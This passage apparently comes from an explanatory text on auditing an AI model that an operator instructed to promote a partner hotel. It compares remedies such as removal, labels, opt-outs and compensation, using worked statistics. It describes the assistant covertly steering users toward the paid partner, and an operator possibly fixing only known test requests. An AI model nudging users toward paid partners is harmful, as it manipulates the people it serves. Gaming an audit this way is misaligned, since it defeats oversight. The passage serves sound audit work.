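| Let users exclude partners | The setting works, and enough people use it | Everyone else still gets the original version |
| Compensate users | Payments match a sound estimate of past losses | Future recommendations stay the same |

Removing the instruction deals most directly with the cause, but the operator has to show that the remaining effect is small. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small test could miss most of the original effect. With 50 runs each of the repaired and neutral versions, the 95% interval would extend about 18 points either side of the measured difference. With 1,000 runs each, it would extend about four points. If the repaired assistant then recommended the Linden 32% of the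 time and the neutral version 31%, the interval would run from about −3 to 5 points. The auditor should repeat the test on old accounts, because the agent may have stored notes about the Linden while the instruction was active.

A label needs another trial with people, since the assistant may still recommend the Linden 52% of the time. Suppose the share who recognise promotion rises from 12% to 60%, but the share who choose the Linden falls only from 41% to 39%. The label would have informed people without much reducing the assistant's influence on their choices. It could even backfire, since Krook cites evidence that telling users they are dealing with an AI can increase their trust in it, although that label differs from one that reveals a payment.

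Even if the operator separates its ads from the answers, information about the partnership can still reach the model through tool results and memory, so the auditor should test the whole product, including both.

A setting that excludes partners may work perfectly but help few people. If 10% of users switch it on and it removes the whole 13-point effect for them, the share of all users who choose the Linden falls only from 41% to 39.7%. The auditor should report the effect on both all users and those who used the setting. Making the exclusion the default would protect far more people.

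Compensation is difficult because nobody can tell which 78 of the 246 people chose the Linden because of the instruction. If each of the 78 lost $25, the total loss was $1,950. Dividing that equally among everyone who chose the hotel gives each person about $8, which is too little for those who lost money and more than the others are owed. Paying all 246 people $25 would cost $6,150 but would fully repay everyone who lost money. The second option seems fairer if the operator hid the partnership, since the operator is then partly responsible for the uncertainty.

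The auditor should write new requests for any re-test and keep them secret, because an operator that has seen the original 400 could fix the assistant for those requests alone. She should also repeat the test after the next model update.
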